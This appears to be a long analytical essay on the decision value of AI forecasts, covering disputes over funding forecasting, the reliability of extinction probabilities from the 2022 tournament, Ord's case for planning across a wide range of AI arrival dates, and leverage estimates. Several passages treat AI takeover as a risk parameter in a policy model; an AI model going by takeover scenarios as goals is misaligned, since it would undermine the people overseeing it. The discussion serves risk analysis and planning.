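Rosenberg argues that clearer estimates of when AI will have large effects help people allocate talent and money better. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, for example, already uses forecasts of AI timelines when advising people on what work to do. But a more accurate forecast helps only people who can act on it. Coefficient Giving points out that most organisations have no clear reason to change their plans if a candidate's chance of winning an election moves from 45% to 60%. It often finds conditional forecasts more useful, such as forecasts of what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax.

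In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued that philanthropists should stop funding forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting useful. He estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. He wrote that those donors' other causes had produced results, such as freeing hens from cages and saving about 200,000 lives from malaria. He saw no comparable case of a forecast leading to a demonstrably better decision, and thought enthusiasts had started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on.

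Coefficient Giving had already closed its Forecasting Fund, which has been inactive since 30 March 2026. The funder still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for work on transformative AI, so the closure doesn't mean it agrees with Abramovitch.

Rosenberg acknowledged his obvious stake in the question and replied with examples. He said the institute had informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, the rules by which a company ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. Most of this work concerned the risk that AI would help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and which safeguards would reduce it. The details are confidential. One critic objected that the policies are poor or ignored, and that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made them worse. Rosenberg answered that superforecasters and specialists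 largely agree about the biological and cyber risks. Their agreement is reassuring, but both groups could be wrong, and outsiders can't compare the policies with what the companies would have written without the institute's advice. Even if the advice was good, it was mostly about the size of these risks and which safeguards work against them, so it is weak evidence that predicting dates is useful.

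The best public example is Open Philanthropy's November 2023 call for better AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. In the institute's 2022 tournament, people who were worried about AI and people who weren't made similar forecasts of progress on existing benchmarks. They still disagreed about the danger, so better scores on those tests were unlikely to settle the argument. Open Philanthropy cited the tournament as evidence that the field needed harder and more realistic tests, and eventually gave $25 million in grants. Rosenberg says the funder told the institute that the forecasts contributed to the idea.

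The tournament had a traceable influence on a large spending decision, although Open Philanthropy also cited other researchers' criticisms of the old benchmarks and might have acted without it. The funder also had ties to the institute. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, commented on a draft of the call, and Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute in December 2022, though it hadn't funded the tournament. The useful finding was that the two camps agreed about benchmarks while disagreeing about risk. The institute could find this only by asking for numbers, which supports Tetlock's case for precision. Showing that the decision was also a good one would require evidence that the new benchmarks were worth $25 million.

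Rosenberg's government examples are weaker. The institute has presented to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on spending, and Britain's science ministry. Senior American national security officials took an interest in its finding that AI might match the best human forecasters within about a year. These examples show that officials are willing to listen, but Rosenberg names no public decision that changed as a result.

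He also pointed to citations in newspapers and in major reports for policymakers, including the *International AI Safety Report*. Another participant in the dispute replied that showing forecasts influenced a policy or a career isn't enough, because the influence might have been harmful. This objection is especially strong because Rosenberg himself says that most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve, so a reader who trusted their forecasts may have planned on having more time than they really had.

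Abramovitch's comparison with malaria nets is too demanding. Rosenberg prefers to compare the institute with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are widely spread and hard to measure. He also argues that forecasting costs little next to the many billions of dollars that governments and philanthropists spend on AI policy. If forecasts cost $100 million and informed $5 billion of spending, they would pay for themselves by making that spending 2% more effective. Nobody has shown that forecasting achieves even this modest improvement.

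Leaders may also ignore accurate forecasts. The founder of Inkling Markets, which began running prediction markets inside organisations in 2006, described work with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. He said that clients who cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, and never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Managers often ignored a forecast when acting on it would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder sold forecasting services, so he has a motive to blame his clients, but if he is right, spending more money on accuracy may do little good. He suggested that leaders agree beforehand how a forecast will affect a decision. At the June conference, Karger advised starting with questions that policymakers care about, which comes close to conceding Abramovitch's complaint that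 forecasting is a tool in search of a problem.

Rosenberg also conceded that forecasting research had had far less impact than he had hoped, and that experts and superforecasters had often done poorly on AI progress. The institute spends most of its money on AI, but it was still trying to use forecasters' scores to identify whose AI forecasts deserve trust. Its panels also included few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, which made it hard to test their view against more gradual ones. He thought forecasts worked best alongside detailed research explaining the reasons for them, but such research often didn't exist. He was unsure whether the field would have enough impact in future.

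A randomised trial could help settle the dispute by giving forecasts to some decision-makers but not others and comparing their choices. A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said during the exchange that she knew of no such trial but was working on one.

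## The view that extinction probabilities are too unreliable for public policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI, an objection that could hold even if a trial showed that forecasts improve decisions in general. In a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic of such a number. The forecaster can point to similar past events, calculate from a theory they both trust, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

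### Past cases and theories

A car insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on which past drivers serve as the reference class, but the estimate is still good enough for setting a price. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and these have happened at different rates.

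People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these cases shows whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it. They accept that extinction from AI differs from political events only in degree. Their objection is therefore a good reason to expect very wide probability ranges, but it doesn't show that past cases provide no information.

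A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur, though nobody has seen one. Data from nuclear tests help physicists work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control the system.

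Even plentiful data may not make an extinction estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses the example of a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular mathematical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand, and extinction is roughly another ten million times beyond that range. A slight bend in the curve could make the probability a thousand times smaller.

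### The tournament's numbers

Without cases or a theory, forecasters have to use their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities that AI would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as a human population below 5,000:

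| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of 8 for 2100 and a factor of 200 for 2030, so they disagreed most about the nearer date, which matters most for decisions today. Answers also varied widely within each group. For 2100, a quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less and a quarter answered 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters answered 1% or more, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read from the institute's graph.

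The participants had months to persuade one another and could win prizes for good explanations, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong about the distant future. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written explanations and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster.

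The format of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. In a separate survey by the institute, college graduates gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When the institute then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute staff member expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the format. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could change these groups' estimates a thousandfold.

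The tournament also gives some idea of how much of the disagreement is about dates. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same deadline for AGI. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what AGI would do once it existed, and a perfect forecast of when it would arrive would have left most of the gap in place.

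These numbers are also old. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters on its current panel had, within nine months, raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. That survey didn't ask about extinction, so we can't assume the superforecasters' 0.38% is still their view.

### Whether a track record would help

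Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy on one kind of question isn't a reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained number on a very different kind. In their example, someone who is good at predicting elections hasn't earned any authority about alien landings. The tournament's results support them so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions with known outcomes had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks.

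Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates very rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never reports less than 1%. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, G overstates it by a factor of ten thousand.

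They then estimate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score, and about a hundred million for the same chance of a better log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning ignores constant factors and starts from G's floor, ε = 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's average advantage is about ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score. Across all events, it is therefore about ε² = 0.0001 with the log score and ε³ = 0.000001 with the Brier score. Luck affects individual scores far more than this. They put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts has a standard error of √(0.1/*N*). After a hundred million forecasts, that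 is about 0.00003, a third of F's log-score advantage. The Brier score takes a trillion forecasts to reach the same ratio.

This calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so that F might lose simply by getting unlucky ones. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then receive identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. On shared questions, F's average advantage with the log score is about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of that advantage is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that F finishes ahead, the expected total advantage has to be about 1.64 standard deviations, which gives

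*N* ≈ 1.64² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

The Brier score needs about 80,000. Both figures are very rough because they depend on the few improbable events that happen. Among 100,000 events, about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those would happen.

So the problem is about a thousand times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor say for the log score, and about ten million times smaller for the Brier score. It is still serious, since the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions. The required number would be far lower if every question were about a rare event. If a forecaster correctly gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happened would be only 5%. Organisers could therefore detect habitual exaggeration with a few hundred well-chosen questions, but they would still have to assume that someone who exaggerates the risk of, say, dam failures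 also exaggerates the risk from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. They point out that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the log score infinitely penalizes anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an estimate near the higher end can be correct. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, which is the overall chance of the event and the right figure for weighing its expected harm.

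They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that people are using high estimates to justify restrictions. One such reason is that people who estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps may treat the steps as independent when they aren't. titotal describes Nate Silver making this mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver multiplied together a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, without allowing for the fact that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

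### What they would have governments use

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or effects on the economy. These events happen often enough for forecasters to build a relevant record, and policies based on such forecasts are usually less drastic. But choosing milestones that matter is difficult. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

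*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, favors policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. It calls a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research might show whether it is. The essay compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. By contrast, the essay argues that a 10% chance of nuclear war mostly reflects events that haven't been decided yet, so further study is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

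The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the two kinds of risk aren't so different. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed tenfold, and unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could settle that question too. The project seems right that the difference is one of degree. Calling a risk speculative is also no reason to neglect it, because information may be especially valuable when research can resolve the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they want governments to fund research on AI risks and monitor how people use AI.

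Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Many of the measures they list, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of accidents, would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. Other measures involve trade-offs. Letting anyone download powerful models, for example, would spread the means of defence and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but it would also make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. They cautiously favour wide access for now, and say governments should be ready to change course.

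*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 sequel, explains further when restrictions need a stronger justification. It considers whether a measure acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A licence that every company needed before releasing a model could meet all three conditions. The paper instead favours screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids. These measures protect against attackers whether or not they use AI.

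### In defence of the numbers

Molly Hickman, who analysed data for the tournament and later worked at Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, only less clearly. When Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that help if the risk is "negligible", readers have to guess how small a risk they mean. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers solve this problem. They note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. That is about a thousand times higher than they would consider optimistic. But readers can see the size of this disagreement only because Khan gave a number, and the comparison implies that Narayanan and Kapoor would call a risk of roughly 0.015% optimistic.

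Hickman also argued that probabilities show how people would respond to new evidence. In her example, a sceptic puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given the attack an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%.

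The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original figure. The error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely" and "more worrying".

Her strongest evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. While Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera were publishing articles that predicted no Russian invasion, Metaculus forecasters raised their probability of one from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened. This shows that a regularly updated number can be useful for an event without close precedents. But invasions are much more common than extinctions, and this question had a deadline about a year away. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters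 and experts think about existential risks*, Karger likewise compared extinction forecasts to the inflation forecasts that economists have tracked since the 1960s. Economists can check those forecasts against actual inflation, so the comparison is a better argument for recording people's views than for trusting them.

### Uncertainty on both sides

A reader of the 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not have to work if it is high. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that governments shouldn't respond to great uncertainty by acting as if they were certain of safety. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic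 was too speculative to worry about because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend doing nothing, and they can defend their caution about restrictions without claiming to know that the risk is low. They think the state has to justify limiting people's freedom, rather than people having to justify being left alone. Someone can hold this political principle at any level of risk. But it doesn't support their further claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely. That is a claim about consequences, which they support by arguing that restrictions concentrate AI in a few places whose failure would be disastrous. This argument has no date or probability, so it is open to the same doubts as the arguments they criticise.

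An unreliable probability can still be useful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a restriction would do as much harm as 100,000 deaths and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. In a world of eight billion people, ignoring future generations, the restriction is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.0125%. The median estimates for 2100 from the tournament's experts and superforecasters are both far above this, so their eightfold disagreement wouldn't affect the decision. If the restriction reduced only the risk before 2030, the relevant medians would be 0.02% for the experts and 0.0001% for the superforecasters, so the experts would support it and the superforecasters would oppose it.

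The tournament's participants faced a version of this problem when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among various threats to humanity. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, so someone deciding where to send a little more money could have followed either group's advice and put AI first. The groups disagreed when the institute asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks, and superforecasters put nuclear weapons first.

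Narayanan and Kapoor can answer the invented example by pointing out that nobody knows whether the restriction would remove a tenth of the risk, and they think it might add to it. This objection is stronger than the unreliability of the 0.0125% comparison, because even a perfect extinction forecast wouldn't show whether the restriction would lower or raise the risk.

### Justifying a number and justifying an argument

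Narayanan and Kapoor demand justification for probabilities, but an untimed argument for a restriction is harder to justify by the same standard. Yudkowsky and Soares give the public reasons to examine, which a bare percentage doesn't. But many reasonable people reject those reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that adopted the argument would also have to explain why the restriction should begin now. A forecaster who publishes a dated probability with the reasoning behind it may fail to convince people, but does address the timing. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and say governments should ignore surveys that only combine researchers' answers.

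The AI Futures Project accuses them of applying the standard unevenly, since they worry that AI will erode social trust although nobody has a precise model of that either. It also objects that they haven't given a probability that transformative AI will arrive by any particular date, despite requests. A reasonable answer to the first charge is that a government needs less proof to support a free press than to ban a model. The proof required would then depend on how much a policy restricts people, regardless of whether its supporters offer a number or an argument. This answer works less well for rules against discrimination by AI systems, because those rules do restrict companies.

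Their case against restricting access to powerful models also depends on timing. In the 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say restrictions would provide a few extra months at most, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. If the gap grew to five years, a restriction could provide enough time to protect hospitals and power grids. Researchers can measure that gap every few months, unlike the probability of extinction.

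## The view that plans should cover the whole range of dates

Narayanan and Kapoor treat disagreement among forecasters as a reason to keep extinction probabilities out of policy. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, responds to a similar disagreement about dates by recommending plans that cover the whole range of credible dates. In his March 2026 Forethought essay, he gives early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for them.

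### Why the range is so wide

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. The median estimate for the full automation of remote work from Ege Erdil, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, was 2045. Anyone who plans for only one of these dates has to assume that people with similar evidence and ability are almost certainly wrong.

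This argument is weaker if one side has shown better judgement, but the other side's view still deserves some weight. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a November conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Someone who thought Erdil four times as likely to be right should still assign this outcome a probability of at least 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%.

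The other reason to plan for the whole range of dates is that most forecasters are unsure themselves. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AI soon, but his distribution, which Ord quotes in the Forethought essay, runs from next year to the middle of the century.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
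| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| Middle 80% of the distribution | 2027 to some time after 2050 | 3 to 100 years away |

The medians are eight years apart partly because the two men define the event differently. Kokotajlo's event happens once a sufficiently capable system exists, whereas Ord's requires the world to be changing already. Each man also gives a one-in-five chance that his event falls outside his range.

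### What a single year hides

The most likely single year in Kokotajlo's distribution was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of the event happening by then. Ord divides the same distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term (which ends in January 2029), 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in all later terms. An official who prepared only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

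Ord also thinks people misunderstand forecasts that give a single year. He says almost everyone told that AI is "four years" away will hear "between three and five", and many will feel entitled to complain if nothing has happened by the named year. Some newspapers had already made a related mistake. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes them for comparing the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with later medians. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 by January 2026. Comparing 2027 with the end of 2030 makes his forecast seem to have moved about a year more than it did.

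Kokotajlo's forecast then moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published a few weeks after Ord's essay, brought the median forward by about a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. By November, Kokotajlo put more than half his probability before 2029, up from 28% in the figures Ord used. Some of the change may come from the project's assumption that nobody slows AI down, which it adopted only in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A funder who had planned around 2030 would have needed a new plan, while one with projects aimed at the whole range of dates would only have needed to move some money from projects aimed at later dates to those aimed at earlier ones.

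### Two mistakes for governments

Ord expects some ministers to hear that experts are unsure and then choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that outcome credible. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. A senator could use the credibility of either outcome as an excuse to ignore the other.

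The second mistake is to wait until the uncertainty ends. Ord thinks it probably won't end until the events are happening, when governments will have time only for crude emergency measures. He is right about complete certainty, but Kokotajlo's revisions show that forecasts can change a lot within months. A government could reasonably delay a measure for a year to learn more, if the measure would still take effect in time.

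In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says the mayor should have an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a similar approach to AI from the research organisation RAND. Under this approach, the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, for example on technology for verifying international agreements and on emergency plans.

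The mayor's two measures are compatible, but some AI policies help if transformative AI arrives at one date and do harm if it arrives at another. Ord's example is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which may keep China behind if transformative AI arrives soon. If it arrives in 2035, they will have given Chinese firms 13 years of protection from foreign competitors in which to build a chip industry, and China may be ahead as a result. Ord thinks a European alternative to the American AI companies, by contrast, would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten. A government has to judge how likely the early and late dates are before deciding on such policies, because it can't simply prepare for every date.

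### A project that takes five years

Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the risks to humanity, because a book has a five-year lead time. He later decided he had overrated this argument. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

If *q* is the chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, and the project would otherwise do *M* times as much good as the best quick alternative, the slow project is better when

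(1 − *q*) × *M* > 1.

With *q* at 20%, Ord's figure, the slow project has to be at least 1.25 times as good as the quick one. At 50%, it has to be at least twice as good. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested that even a 50% loss was small compared with the differences between projects, and Ord agreed. A slow project with ten times the payoff would still be worth eight times the quick one at 20% and five times at 50%. Kokotajlo's March median of 2030 implies a loss of slightly more than half over five years, so even his forecast would not rule out the book.

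Ord thinks people abandon slow projects, such as writing a book, partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived while the book was being printed. That regret would be real, but it doesn't change which choice has the higher expected value.

The claim that many slow projects are ten times better is harder to establish. Ord's main example is Giving What We Can, an organisation he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined. He also cites AI governance, which was barely a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose both examples after they had succeeded, and *M* has to allow for the organisations and fields that failed. Giving What We Can also took 17 years to reach its present size, and after about five years it involved only dozens of people. Ord's own median is 12 years away, so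 a project that needed 17 years to succeed would more likely than not be too late.

His overall estimate is more modest than the tenfold example suggests. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

### The case for concentrating on early dates

The most popular reply to Ord's essay came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. According to 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt accepts the wide range of dates but thinks most people should still aim their work at the early ones. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thinks each person can do more good if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the risk will be higher, and concrete plans will be easier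 to make for a world much like today's. He expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes later.

Ord agrees with nearly all of this for people who, like Greenblatt, already do valuable safety research, but he doesn't think it applies to everyone. Someone with an even chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035 may have no comparable way to help in the next two years.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* examines the claim about early dates in more detail. It defines leverage as how much good a strategy would do if AI arrived at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. It compares cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

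Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and *K* the value of the future if people avoid one, where 0 is the value of a future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Work that raises these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ produces a gain of

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The part before the plus sign is the benefit of making a takeover less likely. The rest is the benefit of improving a future without a takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future without one would go well, so the note's two authors each estimated *K*₀ for the three dates.

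| AI research fully automated by the end of | Author A's estimate | Author B's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

A's and B's estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, but both give 2035 the highest value. They think an early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. Someone who wants to prevent a takeover has more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% more than in the 2035 case on A's figures, or at least 54% more on B's.

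Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once have this advantage. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, their money and the organisations they support could also grow. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. Governments and other donors would probably be spending more by then too, which would leave fewer good opportunities. Forethought therefore suggests that funders trying to prevent a takeover should aim at dates nearer 2035. It tentatively favours 2045 for work on improving a future without a takeover, because a takeover would waste that work and Forethought thinks one is less likely if AI arrives late.

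The estimates of *K*₀ are not robust. The authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest date first. Their argument about spending money is more robust because it doesn't depend on those estimates. It also explains how a researcher and a funder with identical forecasts could reasonably aim at different dates.

### What a wide distribution adds to "we don't know when"

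Ord told 80,000 Hours that "We don't know" is the best short answer to when transformative AI will arrive. His probability distribution is much more informative, because it gives a probability to each period. Half the probability falls within about 12 years, an average of roughly 4% a year, which is well above the 1% a year that could support a case for acting now.

Suppose a foundation uses such a distribution to divide $100 million among projects aimed at different presidential terms, and each doubling of the money aimed at a term adds the same benefit if AI arrives in that term. If *p* is the probability of arrival in a term, *L* is the leverage of work aimed at it and *x* is the money spent on that work, the last dollar adds *pL*/*x* units of benefit. The best division makes this equal for every term, so each term's share is proportional to *p* × *L*. The table shows the shares if leverage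 is the same in every term and if it is twice as high in the current one.

| When AI arrives | Kokotajlo, equal leverage | Kokotajlo, current term doubled | Ord, equal leverage | Ord, current term doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current term | $28m | $44m | $10m | $18m |
| Next term | $35m | $27m | $20m | $18m |
| The term after that | $13m | $10m | $15m | $14m |
| Later | $24m | $19m | $55m | $50m |

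Kokotajlo's columns use his March figures. Ord's are approximate because they interpolate between the few dates he gives. Both forecasts support spending something on every period, but when leverage is equal, the spending they imply for the current term differs almost threefold.

The case for spreading the money also depends on diminishing returns. If the ten-millionth dollar aimed at a term did as much good as the first, the foundation should put everything into the term with the highest *p* × *L*, however uncertain the date. In practice, the best projects for any one term run out, so some spreading makes sense.

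Someone who says only "we don't know when" can't fill in the table. Dividing the money equally between periods isn't neutral, because the result depends on whether the periods are the next four presidential terms or the next four centuries.

A distribution also shows how to change the division as time passes. If AI hasn't arrived by January 2029 and nothing else has changed, Kokotajlo's March figures give a 35/72, or 49%, chance that it arrives in the next term. If it doesn't, the chance for the following term is 13/37, or 35%. Four years without its arrival would be a reason to move money towards later dates, but not to stop preparing for early ones.

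Ord thinks a government may need policies for every period, but individuals should specialise in whatever they do best and rely on others to cover the remaining dates. That works only if somebody keeps track of everyone's combined work. He suspects that AI safety specialists are betting on an early arrival, not just hedging against one, but he isn't sure because it is hard to know what the whole portfolio of work contains.

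## What a better date is worth to a funder of safety work

A foundation that spreads its grants over many possible dates, as Ord recommends, will waste part of its money no matter when transformative AI arrives. Grants that won't produce results until 2040 do little good if it arrives in 2028. A better forecast would reduce the waste, and decision theorists have a formula for calculating what that reduction is worth.

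### The formula

Health economists use the formula to decide which research to pay for. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains it with the example of a policy that halves air pollution from transport. A simplified model predicts that the policy would prevent about 375 strokes a year, with a plausible range from about 120 to 800. The example assumes that the policy is worth its costs only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. On current knowledge, a government should therefore reject it.

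If further research showed that the true figure was 700, the government would adopt the policy and gain the equivalent of 200 prevented strokes. If it showed 300, the government would reject the policy, as it would have done anyway, and gain nothing from the research. The value of perfect information is the average of these gains over all the possible figures, weighted by their probabilities, and it is the most that any research on the question can be worth.

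In symbols, let *V*(*a*, *s*) be the value of taking action *a* when the world is in state *s*, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Then

value of perfect information = E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*a*, *s*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*V*(*a*, *s*)].

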